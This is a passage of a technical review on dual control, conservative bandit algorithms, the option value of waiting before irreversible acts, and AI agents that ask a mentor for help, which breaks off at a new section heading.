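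In 1960 the Soviet engineer Alexander Feldbaum described how an action both steers a system and probes it, producing information for later actions. He called this dual control. A cautious controller also learns, but only as a by-product of actions it chose for other reasons, which Tse (1974) calls "accidental" learning in *Adaptive Dual Control Methods*.

To balance the two roles exactly, a controller has to plan for its own future knowledge. Let $V_t(x, m, p)$ be the lowest expected cost from step $t$ onwards. It satisfies the Bellman equation

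$$V_t(x, m, p) = \min_u \; E\left[x'^2 + V_{t+1}(x', m', p')\right].$$

The action affects both the next deviation $x'$ (steering) and the next estimate $m'$ and its variance $p'$ (probing). At the last step, no later action can benefit from learning, so the solution is the cautious rule. Klenske and Hennig show that with two steps left the calculation already has no closed formula, because the second action depends on the first through a ratio of polynomials.

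A computer can solve the equation numerically if the problem is small enough. *Dual Control of an Integrator with Unknown Gain* (Åström and Helmersson, 1986) does this for the system used here (an integrator is a system in which successive shifts add up, and the gain is the effect $b$). Åström's lecture explains that this was possible because only two numbers matter after rescaling, the deviation relative to the noise and the estimate relative to its uncertainty, so a grid of 128 by 128 values covers every situation. With six unknown effects, the controller would have to track six estimates and 21 variances and covariances, and a grid of the same fineness would need more than $10^{56}$ entries.

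In the three-step solution, the action jumps at a certain point as uncertainty grows, rather than shrinking smoothly. Such a jump occurs when the expected cost has two low points and the lowest switches from one to the other. In Klenske and Hennig's two-step example, the low points lie on either side of zero, so the best controller acts even though its estimate alone would justify little action. In *Dual Control of an Integrator Using Neuro-Dynamic Programming*, Cervin (1998) let the gain drift and trained a small neural network to approximate the dual solution. The network did much better than both certainty equivalence and the cautious rule.

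Probing is not always worth much, though. In five of Bar-Shalom and Tse's seven cases, a cautious rule that planned as if no more observations would arrive did less than half a percent worse than the optimum. They attribute this mainly to the short horizon, which left only one later action to benefit from anything learned. Their own algorithm, which approximates the value of probing, did worse than the cautious rule in six of the seven cases. It did better only in the case where the estimate was zero and some probing was essential.

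### Repairs that engineers use

*Adaptive dual control* (Wittenmark, 2002) explains that many practical designs start from the cautious rule and add some probing, because exact solutions are so rare. The simplest fix is to set a minimum action size, which the controller uses whenever the cautious action would be smaller. Ritschel notes that this doesn't prevent turn-off but adds some disturbance when it happens, so the controller keeps learning a little.

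Another fix is to add a known test signal to the action, either all the time or at chosen moments. This helps even when actions are large, because a controller that always reacts in the same way can fail to learn. In an example from Åström's lecture, each value of a quantity is 0.9 times the previous value plus 0.5 times the action, and the controller always sets the action to −0.2 times the previous value. The quantity therefore shrinks to 0.8 of its value at each step. It would shrink by the same amount if both factors were 1 instead of 0.9 and 0.5, so the controller could not tell these cases apart however much data it collected. A test signal makes them distinguishable because the action is no longer a fixed multiple of the previous value.

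A designer can also cap the uncertainty by requiring each action to be large enough to keep the next variance below a limit $M$. From the formula for $p_{\text{new}}$, this requires

$$u^2 \ge r\left(\frac{1}{M - q} - \frac{1}{p}\right).$$

The faster the effect changes, the more the controller has to disturb the system to keep track of it. With $r = 1$, $p = 3$ and $M = 1$, the action must have a size of at least 0.88 if the drift is 0.1, and at least 3.1 if the drift is 0.9. Once the drift in a single step reaches the limit, no action is large enough.

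One way to soften the cautious rule is to count only part of the variance. *Risk-Sensitive Dual Control* (Dey and Moore, 1997) simulates a drifting integrator with a rule that counts half the variance. With $m = 1$ and $p = 9$, this rule would raise the action from 10% to 18% of full strength. Dey and Moore found that a version with a heavier penalty on large errors had lower losses when the drift variance was four times what the controller assumed, but they had no general way to choose the penalty.

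Some machines need probing because the effect of an action can change sign. In a wood-chip refiner, two plates grind chips into pulp, and narrowing the gap between them normally raises the load on the motor. This effect drifts as the plates wear and suddenly reverses if the layer of pulp between them collapses. A controller with fixed settings may then keep narrowing the gap to raise the load, which lowers it further, until the plates clash. Allison (1994), in *Dual adaptive control of chip refiner motor load*, built a controller that uses part of its control signal to test the refiner continuously so that it can recognise a collapse, and tried it on an industrial refiner.

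Uncertainty about the sign can even justify acting at full strength. Rantzer (2026), in *Minimax optimal dual control*, solves a worst-case version of the problem, in which an opponent picks the disturbances and the unknown effect. The controller compares how well past data fit its estimate and the same estimate with the opposite sign. If the evidence for its estimate is strong enough, it follows certainty equivalence. Otherwise it partly randomises its action while keeping the average squared size the same. With no evidence either way, it could push at full strength in a direction chosen by a coin toss. This guarantees a limit on the total cost in proportion to the disturbances, even for some systems whose deviations grow on their own. But Rantzer assumes a constant effect, so the result doesn't show how much to randomise when the effect drifts.

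### When smaller actions slow down learning

Any system that responds to a high adaptation ratio by acting less strongly risks turn-off, because weaker actions slow its learning and raise the ratio further. In the model above, the information from each step grows with the square of the action. Suppose a system with a ratio of 1, which can just keep up, halves its actions to be safe. It then needs about four times as many steps to learn a changed effect, so its ratio rises to about 4, which would lead it to reduce its actions further.

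Caution slows learning only if larger actions reveal more. The shop sees the same sales figures whatever it orders, so ordering cautiously doesn't slow its learning. Sometimes smaller actions reveal more. *State-Dependent Observation Noise Reintroduces Epistemic Value in Linear-Gaussian Active Inference* (Corva, 2026) gives an example in which a sensor gets noisier as the system moves away from a central point. The system's position has a variance of 2 before a reading. A reading at the centre reduces the variance to 0.67, while one two units away reduces it only to 1.43, so staying at the centre yields about three times as much information.

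Corva also reviews the theory of when a controller can ignore probing. For linear systems with squared costs, certainty equivalence is optimal if actions can't affect how accurately the controller will know the state. Bar-Shalom and Tse believed the reverse also held, but Derpich and Yüksel later found a case where actions do affect accuracy and certainty equivalence is still optimal. So a test isn't always worthwhile just because the controller could learn from it.

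When larger actions do reveal more, a system can sometimes separate its tests from its main work. A bank that blocks every suspicious payment never finds out which were legitimate. It could let through a small random sample of the low-value ones and block the rest, which would limit its losses while keeping its fraud detector up to date.

Very fast change can make even a perfect test useless. Suppose a test reveals $b$ exactly, and $b$ then drifts before the next action. The variance is $q$ again, and the cautious rule gives a strength of $m^2/(m^2+q)$. With $m = 1$ and $q = 0.1$, the strength is 91%, so the test has restored almost full strength. With $q = 9$, it is 10%, because the test result is out of date before the controller can use it. Acting weakly without testing is then the right response. At moderate speeds, a test would still be worthwhile, and acting weakly without one keeps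 the system from catching up.

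## Theory: falling back on a known default

A controller that weakens all its actions gives up some performance and learning at every step. A system that already has a reliable default can instead be cautious by using it most of the time and limiting how much reward it risks on anything else, as a hospital does when it gives most patients the standard treatment and tests a new one on a few.

### A budget for experiments

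The multi-armed bandit is the usual model here too. *Conservative Bandits* (Wu, Shariff and colleagues, 2016) adds a default option and a limit on how far the learner may fall behind it. The paper's example is a company that wants to try new content on its website but depends on its daily income. It can't afford for its total earnings to be, at any point, more than 10% below what the present site would have earned by then.

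Let $\mu_0$ be the default's average reward, and $\mu_{I_s}$ the average reward of the option the learner picks in round $s$. For a chosen share $\alpha$, the rule is

$$\sum_{s=1}^{t} \mu_{I_s} \;\ge\; (1-\alpha)\,\mu_0\, t \qquad \text{for every round } t.$$

The learner's budget is the amount by which the left side exceeds the right. Each default round adds $\alpha\mu_0$ to it, and an option that earns less than $(1-\alpha)\mu_0$ reduces it.

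A learner can obey the rule by building up its budget before it experiments, a strategy Wu and colleagues call BudgetFirst. It calculates the most that an ordinary bandit algorithm could lose over the whole period, plays the default until the budget covers that loss, and then experiments freely. With $\mu_0 = 0.5$ and $\alpha = 0.1$, the budget grows by 0.05 per round, so a possible loss of 500 takes 10,000 default rounds to cover. If the best option is worth 0.6, those rounds add 1,000 to the regret. Over a period four times as long, the possible loss doubles, and so do the number of default rounds and the regret they add. BudgetFirst therefore multiplies the regret by a factor proportional to $1/(\alpha\mu_0)$.

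Their better algorithm, Conservative UCB, saves only as much as the next experiment needs. (UCB stands for upper confidence bound.) In each round it first calculates a range for every option's average reward, which narrows as trials accumulate. It then nominates the option $J_t$ with the highest upper end, because such an option is either good or still poorly understood. Before trying it, the algorithm tests whether the budget would survive a bad result. It values each past choice, and the nominated trial, at the lower end of the option's range, and subtracts what the rule requires. If the learner has picked option $i$ a total of $n_i$ times so far, and $\ell_i$ is the lower end of that option's range, the budget after a bad result would be

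$$B = \ell_{J_t} + \sum_{i} n_i\, \ell_i - (1-\alpha)\,\mu_0\, t.$$

If $B$ is zero or more, the learner tries the nominated option. Otherwise it plays the default, which adds to the budget, and runs the test again in the next round.

This costs less because UCB soon stops trying poor options. It tries an option whose average is $\Delta$ below the best only about $4L/\Delta^2$ times, where $L$ grows roughly with the logarithm of the number of rounds. The default rounds have to pay for this limited number of trials, and after that the learner's usual choices earn enough to satisfy the rule. With $K$ alternatives and $T$ rounds, the regret is at most of the order of

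$$\sqrt{KTL} + \frac{KL}{\alpha\mu_0}.$$

The first term is the loss from ordinary UCB, and the second is the extra loss from following the rule, which hardly grows with $T$. Wu and colleagues prove that no algorithm can do much better in the worst case, even if the rule applies only to the final total.

### Nine default rounds for one trial

A loss that is small over a long period can still be too large if the world changes before the learner has finished incurring it. With a default worth 0.5 per round and $\alpha = 0.1$, the rule requires 0.45 per round. An unproven option might earn nothing, which would leave the learner 0.45 short. Each default round earns 0.05 more than required, so it takes nine of them to cover one trial.

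Suppose the learner needs forty trials to find out whether an option is better than the default. (When each trial pays either 1 or nothing, this is about enough to tell an average of 0.7 from one of 0.5.) To run forty trials, it must also play 360 default rounds, which makes 400 rounds in all. If the best option changes every 100 rounds, the learner completes only ten of the forty trials before each change, so it never finds out whether the option is better.

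In general, one trial needs $(1-\alpha)/\alpha$ default rounds, so $n$ trials take $n/\alpha$ rounds. The last column of the table gives the adaptation ratio when the best option changes every 100 rounds. Without the rule, the ratio would be 0.4.

| Permitted loss ($\alpha$) | Default rounds per trial | Rounds needed for 40 trials | Adaptation ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 99 | 4,000 | 40 |
| 0.1 | 9 | 400 | 4 |
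| 0.25 | 3 | 160 | 1.6 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 80 | 0.8 |

Tightening this rule whenever a system's ratio is high would raise the ratio further, much as weaker actions do in the turn-off phenomenon.

These figures are for a learner that starts with no budget and gives an unproven option no credit. Conservative UCB is nearly that strict. With Wu and colleagues' simplest confidence ranges, one alternative and a 1% risk of error, the range for an option that has averaged 0.7 over forty trials still extends down to zero. The algorithm therefore deducts the full 0.45 from the budget for each trial, even though the option has been earning more than the default. By contrast, a learner that has earned 0.6 per round for 1,000 rounds has a true budget of 150, enough for 333 trials of an option that earns nothing.

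### When the options change, and when the default does

The proofs for Conservative UCB assume that every option's average reward stays fixed. If the alternatives change but the default doesn't, the guarantee on total reward still nearly holds. The learner has already received its past rewards, so its estimate of their total stays sound even if the options have since changed. Only its forecast for the next round can be badly wrong, and that error can lose at most one round's reward before the budget reflects it.

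The promise about regret does fail, because the confidence ranges describe the options as they used to be. Suppose an option averages 0.6 over 1,000 rounds and then drops to 0.2. Its overall average stays above the default's 0.5 for another 333 rounds. A learner that goes by averages would keep choosing it, and would earn 100 less than the default over those rounds. It still wouldn't break the rule, because the rule applies to total reward, so gains from the good period can offset losses in the bad one. Its total would be 667, above the required 600.

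Forgetting old data would help the learner detect the drop, but it would also widen the confidence ranges. With the same settings as before, an option that averages 0.6 over the latest 100 trials still has a confidence range that extends down to zero, so a learner that kept only those trials could never count on the option to earn anything.

A decaying default is more serious, because the rule measures safety against it. If the default's reward falls from 0.5 to 0.2, a learner that earns 0.18 is still within 10% of it. A company that needs 0.45 per round to pay its bills would go bankrupt while its algorithm satisfied the rule. If the algorithm still uses 0.5 as the default's value, it also counts each default round as adding 0.05 to the budget. Each such round now falls 0.25 short of the original floor of 0.45, so the learner gets further behind the more it falls back.

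Kazerouni, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2016), in *Conservative Contextual Linear Bandits*, allow the default's reward to vary from round to round, for example with the visitor to a website. The learner must know this reward or be able to estimate it, and the reward must never fall below a minimum $r_l$. Apart from logarithmic factors, their upper limit on the number of default rounds is inversely proportional to $\Delta_l + \alpha r_l$, where $\Delta_l$ is the smallest gap between the default and the best option. If the default is sometimes the best option, $\Delta_l$ is zero, and lowering the minimum from 0.5 to 0.05 raises the limit at least tenfold. Their proof also assumes a fixed relation between the visitor's features and the reward, so it covers changes in who visits but not in what visitors like.

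### Guarantees for changing worlds

Newer algorithms can handle rewards that change, but each relies on something else staying fixed. *Bandits in Flux* (Si Salem, 2026) lets both the losses from actions and the limits on them change in every round. Its algorithm penalizes exceeding the limit, raises the penalty after each violation, and lowers it when there is room to spare. It also keeps a small probability of trying each action so it can notice changes. Over $T$ rounds, the total violation grows roughly as $\sqrt{T}$. For a million rounds, that is on the order of 1,000, or 0.001 per round.

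Si Salem's proof needs some fixed mix of actions that stays within the limits by a margin $\rho$ in every round. This mix serves as a default that never decays, although the learner doesn't have to know which mix it is. A smaller margin forces the algorithm to learn in smaller steps. The best regret bound also requires the learner to know in advance how much the world will change. Without that knowledge, the regret bound based on the total change in costs grows by a factor of $T^{1/9}$ over $T$ rounds, or about 4.6 for a million rounds, while the bound on violations keeps its order. The learner has to meet the limits only on average over the long run, which suits an energy or advertising budget but not a car, because many safe trips can't make up for a crash.

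A learner that can see what every option would have earned can guarantee a much smaller shortfall against the default. Under Wu and colleagues' rule, a learner may fall behind the default by 0.05 per round, which comes to 500 after 10,000 rounds. *Learning Safely Without Knowing the World* (Hu, Cai and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, 2026) describes COMPASS-Hedge, an algorithm that limits the expected shortfall over $T$ rounds to the order of $\log^2 T$, however the environment behaves. It mixes the default with an ordinary learning algorithm, which at first gets very little weight. Once some alternative has beaten the default by a wide enough margin, COMPASS-Hedge doubles that weight. By then the mixture has gained nearly as much over the default as it could lose in the next phase.

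Hu and colleagues tested COMPASS-Hedge on daily prices of S&P 500 shares from 2015 to 2024, with a fund that tracks the index as the baseline. It stayed close to the fund, while two standard versions of the learning algorithm fell well behind. But the guarantee only limits how far the learner can fall behind the baseline, so a learner that stays close to an index fund will still fall with it in a crash.

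When the learner sees only the results of its own choices, it can't guarantee such a strict floor for an ordinary default. *Prudent-Banker* (Hu, Cai and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, 2026) cites a theorem by Tor Lattimore that if an algorithm is guaranteed to keep its regret against one particular option below a constant, then in some worlds its regret against another option grows in proportion to time. Such a learner has to choose the default almost always, so it can't detect that another option has become better.

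Prudent-Banker avoids the impossibility by assuming a baseline that gives every option at least a small probability $\delta$. It then keeps the expected shortfall nearly constant, even if results arrive late. However, its regret bound is proportional to $1/\sqrt{\delta}$, so making $\delta$ a hundred times smaller makes the bound ten times larger. The baseline assumption is also hard to meet where safety matters most, because if one option is catastrophic, the supposedly safe baseline must still choose it occasionally.

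Late results also create what the paper calls "hidden debt". If they arrive 20 rounds late, a learner can repeat a harmful choice 20 times before it receives the first result. When delays are long, Prudent-Banker therefore requires more evidence against the baseline before it gives the learning algorithm more weight. In a simulation with 100 options, 50,000 rounds and a best option that kept changing, Prudent-Banker's loss relative to the baseline stayed bounded with and without delays. Conservative UCB stayed slightly closer to the best fixed option, but only because the researchers had made that option its default. In a real deployment, nobody would know in advance which option that is.

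### The measured price of safety

These theorems give orders of growth, which leave out constants that matter in practice. In *Conservative Dueling Bandits*, Deb, Ghavamzadeh and Banerjee (2026) measured the loss from caution in simulations where a learner shows a user two items and sees only which one the user prefers. Companies collect the same kind of feedback to train language models. A pair's score depends on its better item, and the total score must stay above a fraction $1-\alpha$ of what the default item would have scored.

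| | First test | Second test |
|---|---|---|
| Required share of the default's score | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| Lowest share, unconstrained learner | 0.839 | 0.862 |
| Rounds below the requirement, of 10,000 | about 100 | about 190 |
| Lowest share, conservative learner | 0.991 | 1.014 |
| Regret of the conservative learner, relative to the unconstrained one | 1.39 times | 2.69 times |
| Regret of always using the default, relative to the conservative learner | 3.5 times | 2.47 times |

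The unconstrained learners broke the rule only at the start, when they had the least data. The conservative learners never broke it in these runs (the shares are averages over 50 runs), and they had far less regret than a system that always used the default. In the second test, the rule's effect on performance depended on how strict it was. When Deb and colleagues relaxed the required share to 0.95 or less, the conservative learner did at least as well as the unconstrained one.

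Part of this success comes from how the learner falls back. Deb and colleagues have it show the default item alongside a different one. Only the better item counts, so the pair is always at least as good as the default alone, and the learner can choose a second item that it will learn from. If it showed the default next to itself, the user's choice would be random and reveal nothing, so the learner would stop learning just when it was too uncertain to experiment. Few systems can take the safe action and test another at the same time, though. For example, a car at a junction can't both stop and drive on.

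Users' tastes in these simulations never changed, so the learners incurred a penalty for the uncertain early period only once. If tastes shifted every few hundred rounds, a learner would go through such a period repeatedly, and the penalty would be higher than 1.39 or 2.69.

### Learning less when knowledge expires soon

All these algorithms limit experiments according to the losses they might cause. In a fast-changing world, it also matters how long the results stay useful. *Non-Stationary Bandit Learning via Predictive Sampling* (Liu, Kuang and Van Roy, 2022) illustrates this with two coins that pay a dollar for heads. The first lands heads 99% of the time. The second is equally likely to be a coin that always lands heads or one that never does, and at each step there is a 99% chance that someone swaps it for a new one of unknown type. A single toss reveals the second coin's type, but that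 result is of little use because the coin will almost certainly have been swapped by the next toss.

The best policy is to toss only the first coin, which earns 99 cents per step on average. Thompson sampling, which picks options according to their chance of being the best, tosses the second coin at least 49.5% of the time because that coin might be the perfect one. It earns at most 75 cents per step.

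Liu and colleagues' method, predictive sampling, gives less weight to knowledge that won't last. At each step, the learner samples one possible sequence of all future rewards from its beliefs. It then calculates the reward it would expect from each option now if that sequence came true, and picks the option with the highest. Knowing that the second coin will land heads next time reveals little about its type now, because someone will probably have swapped it in between. The coin's estimated reward therefore stays close to 0.5, and the learner never tosses it. If swaps happened in only 1% of steps, the same sequence would raise the estimate to 0.995, just above the first coin's 0.99, and the learner would sometimes try the second coin.

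Liu and colleagues prove that in some worlds Thompson sampling collects almost no reward while predictive sampling collects nearly the maximum. When nothing changes, the two methods behave identically. Besbes and colleagues, by contrast, concluded that a changing world calls for more experimenting. The two conclusions are compatible, because updating old results is worthwhile only if the new results stay accurate long enough to make up for the reward lost in getting them.

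Another way to learn less is to aim for something easier than the best action at every step. In their Theorem 2, Min and Russo let the designer choose a slower-moving target, such as the best sequence of actions that switches at most $m$ times. The learner then picks each action with the probability that it is the target's current action. Its regret against the target satisfies

$$\text{regret per step} \;\le\; \sqrt{\Gamma^{\dagger}\, I^{\dagger}},$$

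where $I^{\dagger}$ is the information about the world that following the target requires per step, and $\Gamma^{\dagger}$ is the price of learning it. With two options and 1,000 steps, allowing 5 switches instead of 200 reduces Min and Russo's limit on $I^{\dagger}$ about twentyfold, and so lowers the regret bound by a factor of more than four. This holds even if the truly best action has a very short effective time horizon.

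The learner's full loss also includes the gap between the target and the best action. A target that never switches is easy to follow but may be a poor choice, while always switching to the best action may make the target impossible to follow. Min and Russo also suggest a target that changes only when its current action has become worse than the best one by more than a set threshold. A learner following this target ignores changes that make little difference to its performance and responds to larger ones, which fits the risk view better than the speed view.

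In the extreme case, the system follows a default fixed in advance. This requires no information about the world, so the bound is zero and the whole loss comes from the gap between the default and the best action. Faster change makes the best action harder to track without improving the default. Falling back is therefore the right response to a high adaptation ratio only if the default still performs better than the learner's imperfect attempts to keep up.

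## Theory: waiting, irreversible choices and asking for help

A learner that falls back on a default can make up a small loss with later gains, but some losses are permanent. A city that builds on a wetland can't undo the decision if it later discovers that the wetland was protecting it from floods. When an act is irreversible, a natural form of caution is to wait, and economists have worked out what waiting is worth.

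### A higher bar for acts that can't be undone

The argument goes back to *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) and to a similar result that Claude Henry published the same year. *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher, 1997) restates it with a tract of land that a planner can develop or preserve in each of two periods. Development is permanent. At the start of the second period, the planner learns what each use will be worth from then on.

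Let $D$ be the second-period value of developed land and $P$ that of preserved land. A planner who preserves now and decides again later expects $E[\max(D,P)]$. One who fixes the later choice in advance expects only the larger of the two averages. The difference,

$$E[\max(D,P)] - \max\left(E[D],\,E[P]\right),$$

is the option value. It is never negative, because a planner who learns something can always ignore it. Suppose $D$ is 20 or 0 with equal chance and $P$ is 8. Deciding in advance gives 10, while deciding later gives 20 half the time and 8 otherwise, which averages 14. Developing now locks in the average of 10, so it has to earn at least 4 more than preservation in the first period to be worthwhile. This higher bar does not depend on any dislike of risk.

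Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck developed the same idea for business investment. *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment* (Pindyck, 1990) gives the example of a factory that costs $800 and makes one widget a year forever. A widget sells for $100 now, but next year the price will move to $150 or $50, with equal chance, and stay there. At 10% interest, building now brings an expected profit of $300, while waiting a year and building only if the price rises brings $386. Although the factory would be worth $1,100 today, the firm should build at once only if the factory costs less than $642.

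The $86 gain from waiting combines two effects, the value of learning and the cost of delay. *On option values in environmental and resource economics* (Traeger, 2014) distinguishes the two. If the firm waited a year without learning anything, its $300 would shrink to $273, so the delay costs $27. Learning is worth $114 to a firm that waits.

The OECD's guidance on cost-benefit analysis lists three conditions for an option value: uncertainty, irreversibility and an opportunity to learn. What the decision maker learns must also still be true when the act takes effect, and for as long as its consequences last. This further condition is easy to miss because it already holds in the examples. Pindyck's firm can rely on next year's price because that price never changes again.

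Suppose instead that in each later year the price may reset at random to $150 or $50, and that the firm can keep waiting while the price is low. Building now is still worth $300, since the average price is the same. The value of waiting falls from $386 to $348 if the yearly chance of a reset is 10%, and to $305 if it is 50%. Above 63%, the firm should build at once, because a high price is then too weak a sign of the factory's lifetime earnings to justify waiting a year to see it.

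Economists have also debated whether the argument holds when the choice is a matter of degree, such as how much land to develop. *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect* (Narain, Hanemann and Fisher, 2002) defines the effect to mean that a decision maker who expects a more informative signal should keep at least as much freedom to choose later as one who expects a less informative signal. Larry Epstein had argued in 1980 that this often fails. For example, a firm that buys machines now and hires workers after learning the price may want more or fewer machines than if it could not learn the price first, depending on how easily workers can replace machines. Narain and colleagues conclude that the effect holds widely and that the genuine exceptions are special cases. By their definition, fast change weakens the case for keeping options open, because a signal that may be out of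 date when the decision maker acts is less informative.

### When the information expires

A small example separates the effects of irreversibility, change and delay. An irreversible act yields +10 or −12 with equal probability, so acting now has an expected value of −1. A decision maker who waits learns for certain which outcome applies, but with probability $c$ the situation resets before they act, and both outcomes become equally likely again.

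After a bad signal, the decision maker refrains and gets nothing. After a good one, the act pays 10 if nothing has changed and is worth −1 on average if the situation has reset. Waiting is therefore worth

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left[\,10(1-c) - c\,\right] = 5 - 5.5c.$$

Once $c$ exceeds about 0.91, even a good signal doesn't justify the act, and waiting is worth zero because the decision maker never acts.

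In the last column of the table, anyone who doesn't act at once loses 3, including someone who never acts. A driver stopped on a railway crossing is in this position, since staying there is dangerous whatever the driver decides later.

| Chance of a reset ($c$) | Acting at once | Waiting, if delay is free | Waiting, if delay costs 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | 5 | 2 |
| 0.25 | −1 | 3.63 | 0.63 |
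| 0.5 | −1 | 2.25 | −0.75 |
| 0.75 | −1 | 0.88 | −2.13 |
| 1 | −1 | 0 | −3 |

If delay carries no penalty, refraining is right at every speed of change. At low speeds this is because the decision maker will learn something useful, and at very high speeds it is because the act is a bad bet. If delay carries a penalty of 3, acting at once beats waiting when $c$ passes about 0.55. The act is no better than before, but the information has become too unreliable to justify the delay. Central banks sometimes act early for a related reason.

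These results can be expressed in terms of an adaptation ratio, $d/\tau$, where $d$ is the number of steps that learning and acting take and $\tau$ is the average number of steps between random resets. Then $c = 1 - e^{-d/\tau}$, and the switch to acting at once comes at a ratio of 0.79. If the act gained 12 or lost 10 instead, the switch would come at 0.45. If the loss from delay were less than 1, the switch would never come, because doing nothing would always lose less than the act. This counts against the speed view, both because the ratio at which the best response changes depends on the stakes and because the best response above that ratio can be to act rather than hold back.

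Waiting can also be irreversible. If a town postpones building a sewage plant until it knows how much its sewage damages a lake, it avoids a sunk cost, but the lake may not recover. In such cases, acting and waiting both have option value, so irreversibility alone doesn't determine which choice is the cautious one.

### An agent that assumes the worst

The land planner learns the truth by waiting, but many AI systems would learn about an action only by trying it, which is no use if the action can be fatal. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a "Heaven or Hell" problem. One of two actions leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and the agent can't tell in advance which is which. No learning rule can guarantee a good result, so the agent needs outside help.

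*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an idealised agent that can hand any decision to a mentor, either a human or a policy known to be safe. The agent keeps a list of possible models of the world, each with a probability that it updates as it learns. A number $\beta$ between 0 and 1 sets its pessimism. At each step, the agent selects models, starting with the most probable, until their probabilities add up to more than $\beta$. It then values each plan by the worst result that any of these models predicts, and picks the plan with the highest value.

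Suppose the agent has three main models, with probabilities of 60%, 30% and 8%. A familiar plan earns 0.5 in all of them. A new plan earns 0.9 in the first, 0.8 in the second and nothing in the third. With $\beta = 0.8$, the agent considers only the first two models and chooses the new plan. With $\beta = 0.95$, it also considers the third, so it values the new plan at zero and chooses the familiar one.

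The agent decides whether to defer by drawing one model of the world and one of the mentor from its beliefs, then calculating how well that mentor would do in that world. The mentor decides if the result exceeds the agent's own worst-case value by more than a random margin, or if every plan has a worst-case value of zero.

Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as its mentor, and that the probability of deferring approaches zero. Their safety theorem concerns any event $E$ that has never happened and that a computer could recognise within set limits of time and memory. With a probability of at least

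$$1 - \frac{1-\beta}{c_E\, w},$$

the agent will never be the first to cause $E$. Here $w$ is the initial probability of the true model. The proof imagines a second model that matches the true one until $E$ happens and then gives zero reward forever, and $c_E$ is its probability relative to the true model's. As long as $E$ hasn't happened, no observation can tell the two models apart, so their relative probability never changes. If $\beta$ is high enough, the agent always takes the disaster model into account and avoids $E$. Nobody has to tell the agent what $E$ is or that it would be bad.

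The required pessimism can be extreme. If the true model starts with a probability of 1% and the disaster model is a thousand times less likely, a 99% guarantee requires $\beta = 0.9999999$. In an AI Alignment Forum post with the same title as the paper, Cohen (michaelcohen, 2020) wrote that he didn't know how useful the agent would be at a level of pessimism that made it safe. Rohin Shah commented that such an agent might end up always deferring. Literally always deferring would contradict the proof that deferring dies out, but the proof gives no limit on how long that takes.

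*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) describes a newer design with a known rate. The agent earns rewards between 0 and 1 but believes that a reward as low as $-L$ is possible. Once it regularly earns high rewards, it sees little to gain from a new scheme and much to lose. It hands control to a mentor whenever its predicted value drops to −1. With $L = 100$, an agent that otherwise expects the top reward would hand over control at a 2% chance of permanent disaster. It also hands over control at random moments to learn from its mentors, and does this less often over time.

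Their theorem shows that the share of steps on which the agent falls short of its best mentor shrinks over time, but slowly. If the agent uses the theorem's settings and looks about 100 steps ahead, random handovers alone leave a mentor in control about 70% of the time around step one million, and 26% around step one billion. Better settings may exist, but these figures lend some support to Shah's objection.

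### Asking less and less often

Another approach does not use probabilities over whole worlds. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies an agent whose payoff in each round is its chance of avoiding catastrophe in that round. Its overall chance of survival is the product of these payoffs. The agent never sees the payoffs and learns only by asking a mentor what to do. It can reuse an answer in a similar situation, which adds a risk of at most a constant $L$ times the distance between the two situations.

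Their first result is that, in general, an agent that asks for help less and less often is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case, even if its mentor never would. The proof divides the possible situations into many sections, each of which needs its own answer. With 10,000 sections, a million rounds and $L = 1$, an agent that has answers for only a few sections has to guess in the rest and is wrong about half the time. Each mistake adds an average risk of catastrophe of 1 in 40,000, so after half a million mistakes the agent's chance of having avoided one is below 1 in 100,000.

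The positive result assumes that the mentor follows a rule from a known set, and that the set is simple enough for an ordinary algorithm to learn. The agent uses such an algorithm to predict what the mentor would do. It follows the prediction only if the mentor has already recommended the same action in a nearby situation, and otherwise it asks. Learning limits the number of mistakes, and asking in unfamiliar situations limits the harm from each one. If the agent makes at most 20 mistakes, $L = 1$ and the earlier answers it relies on are never more than 0.001 away, the total added risk is at most 2%.

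In the 2025 paper, Plaut and colleagues extend this from survival to reward. They prove that an agent can earn nearly as much reward as its mentor in a world with irreversible steps, while the share of rounds in which it asks for help approaches zero. Leaving out constants, that share is $T^{-1/(2n+2)}$ after $T$ rounds, where $n$ is the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation. For a million rounds, this is 3% with one dimension and 53% with ten. Their method also needs a perfect measure of how similar two situations are, and they say that obtaining one remains a major open problem.

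### When the answers go out of date

In both papers by Plaut and colleagues, the mentor's policy never changes. In the later paper, the rules by which actions lead to new situations are also fixed. The earlier paper lets payoffs change from round to round, but only if old answers remain nearly as good as before. The agent therefore keeps every answer it gets in an unfamiliar situation.

These guarantees can still cover changes that the agent can see. If a flood makes a road look unlike any the agent has met, the agent asks the mentor for help. But if a rule changes and everything looks the same, the agent follows the mentor's outdated advice from a similar situation. It can't notice the harm, because it never observes payoffs. The agent also asks at random moments, which could reveal that the mentor now acts differently, but these questions also become rarer.

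Cohen and Hutter assume less, because their agent's models can depend on the whole history, so the world may change in any way that one of those models describes. They warn that in a changing environment, an action the mentor once took may no longer be safe. Their theorem still has a similar gap, because it covers only events that have never happened before. "Entering the underpass after the flood warning" is a new event even if the agent has driven through a hundred times. If no warning reaches the agent, entering the underpass is the same event as before, and the precedent counts in favour of driving in.

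Any guarantee that questions will die out depends on answers that last. Suppose situations fall into $N$ groups that come up at random, and an answer for one group stays valid for $\tau$ rounds. After each question, the agent can use the answer for $\tau$ rounds and then waits $N$ rounds on average for that group to come up again. It therefore has to ask in a share

$$\frac{N}{N+\tau}$$

of all rounds, however long it has been learning. With 1,000 groups, this is 1% if answers last 99,000 rounds, 50% if they last 1,000, and 91% if they last 100. An agent in a fast-changing world therefore needs a mentor permanently, while the theorems assume that one is available whenever the agent asks and answers before the world moves on. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that a mentor may not always be available. Many agents asking at once can also overwhelm their helpers, as happened to Waymo's cars in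 San Francisco.

### When the mentor is behind too

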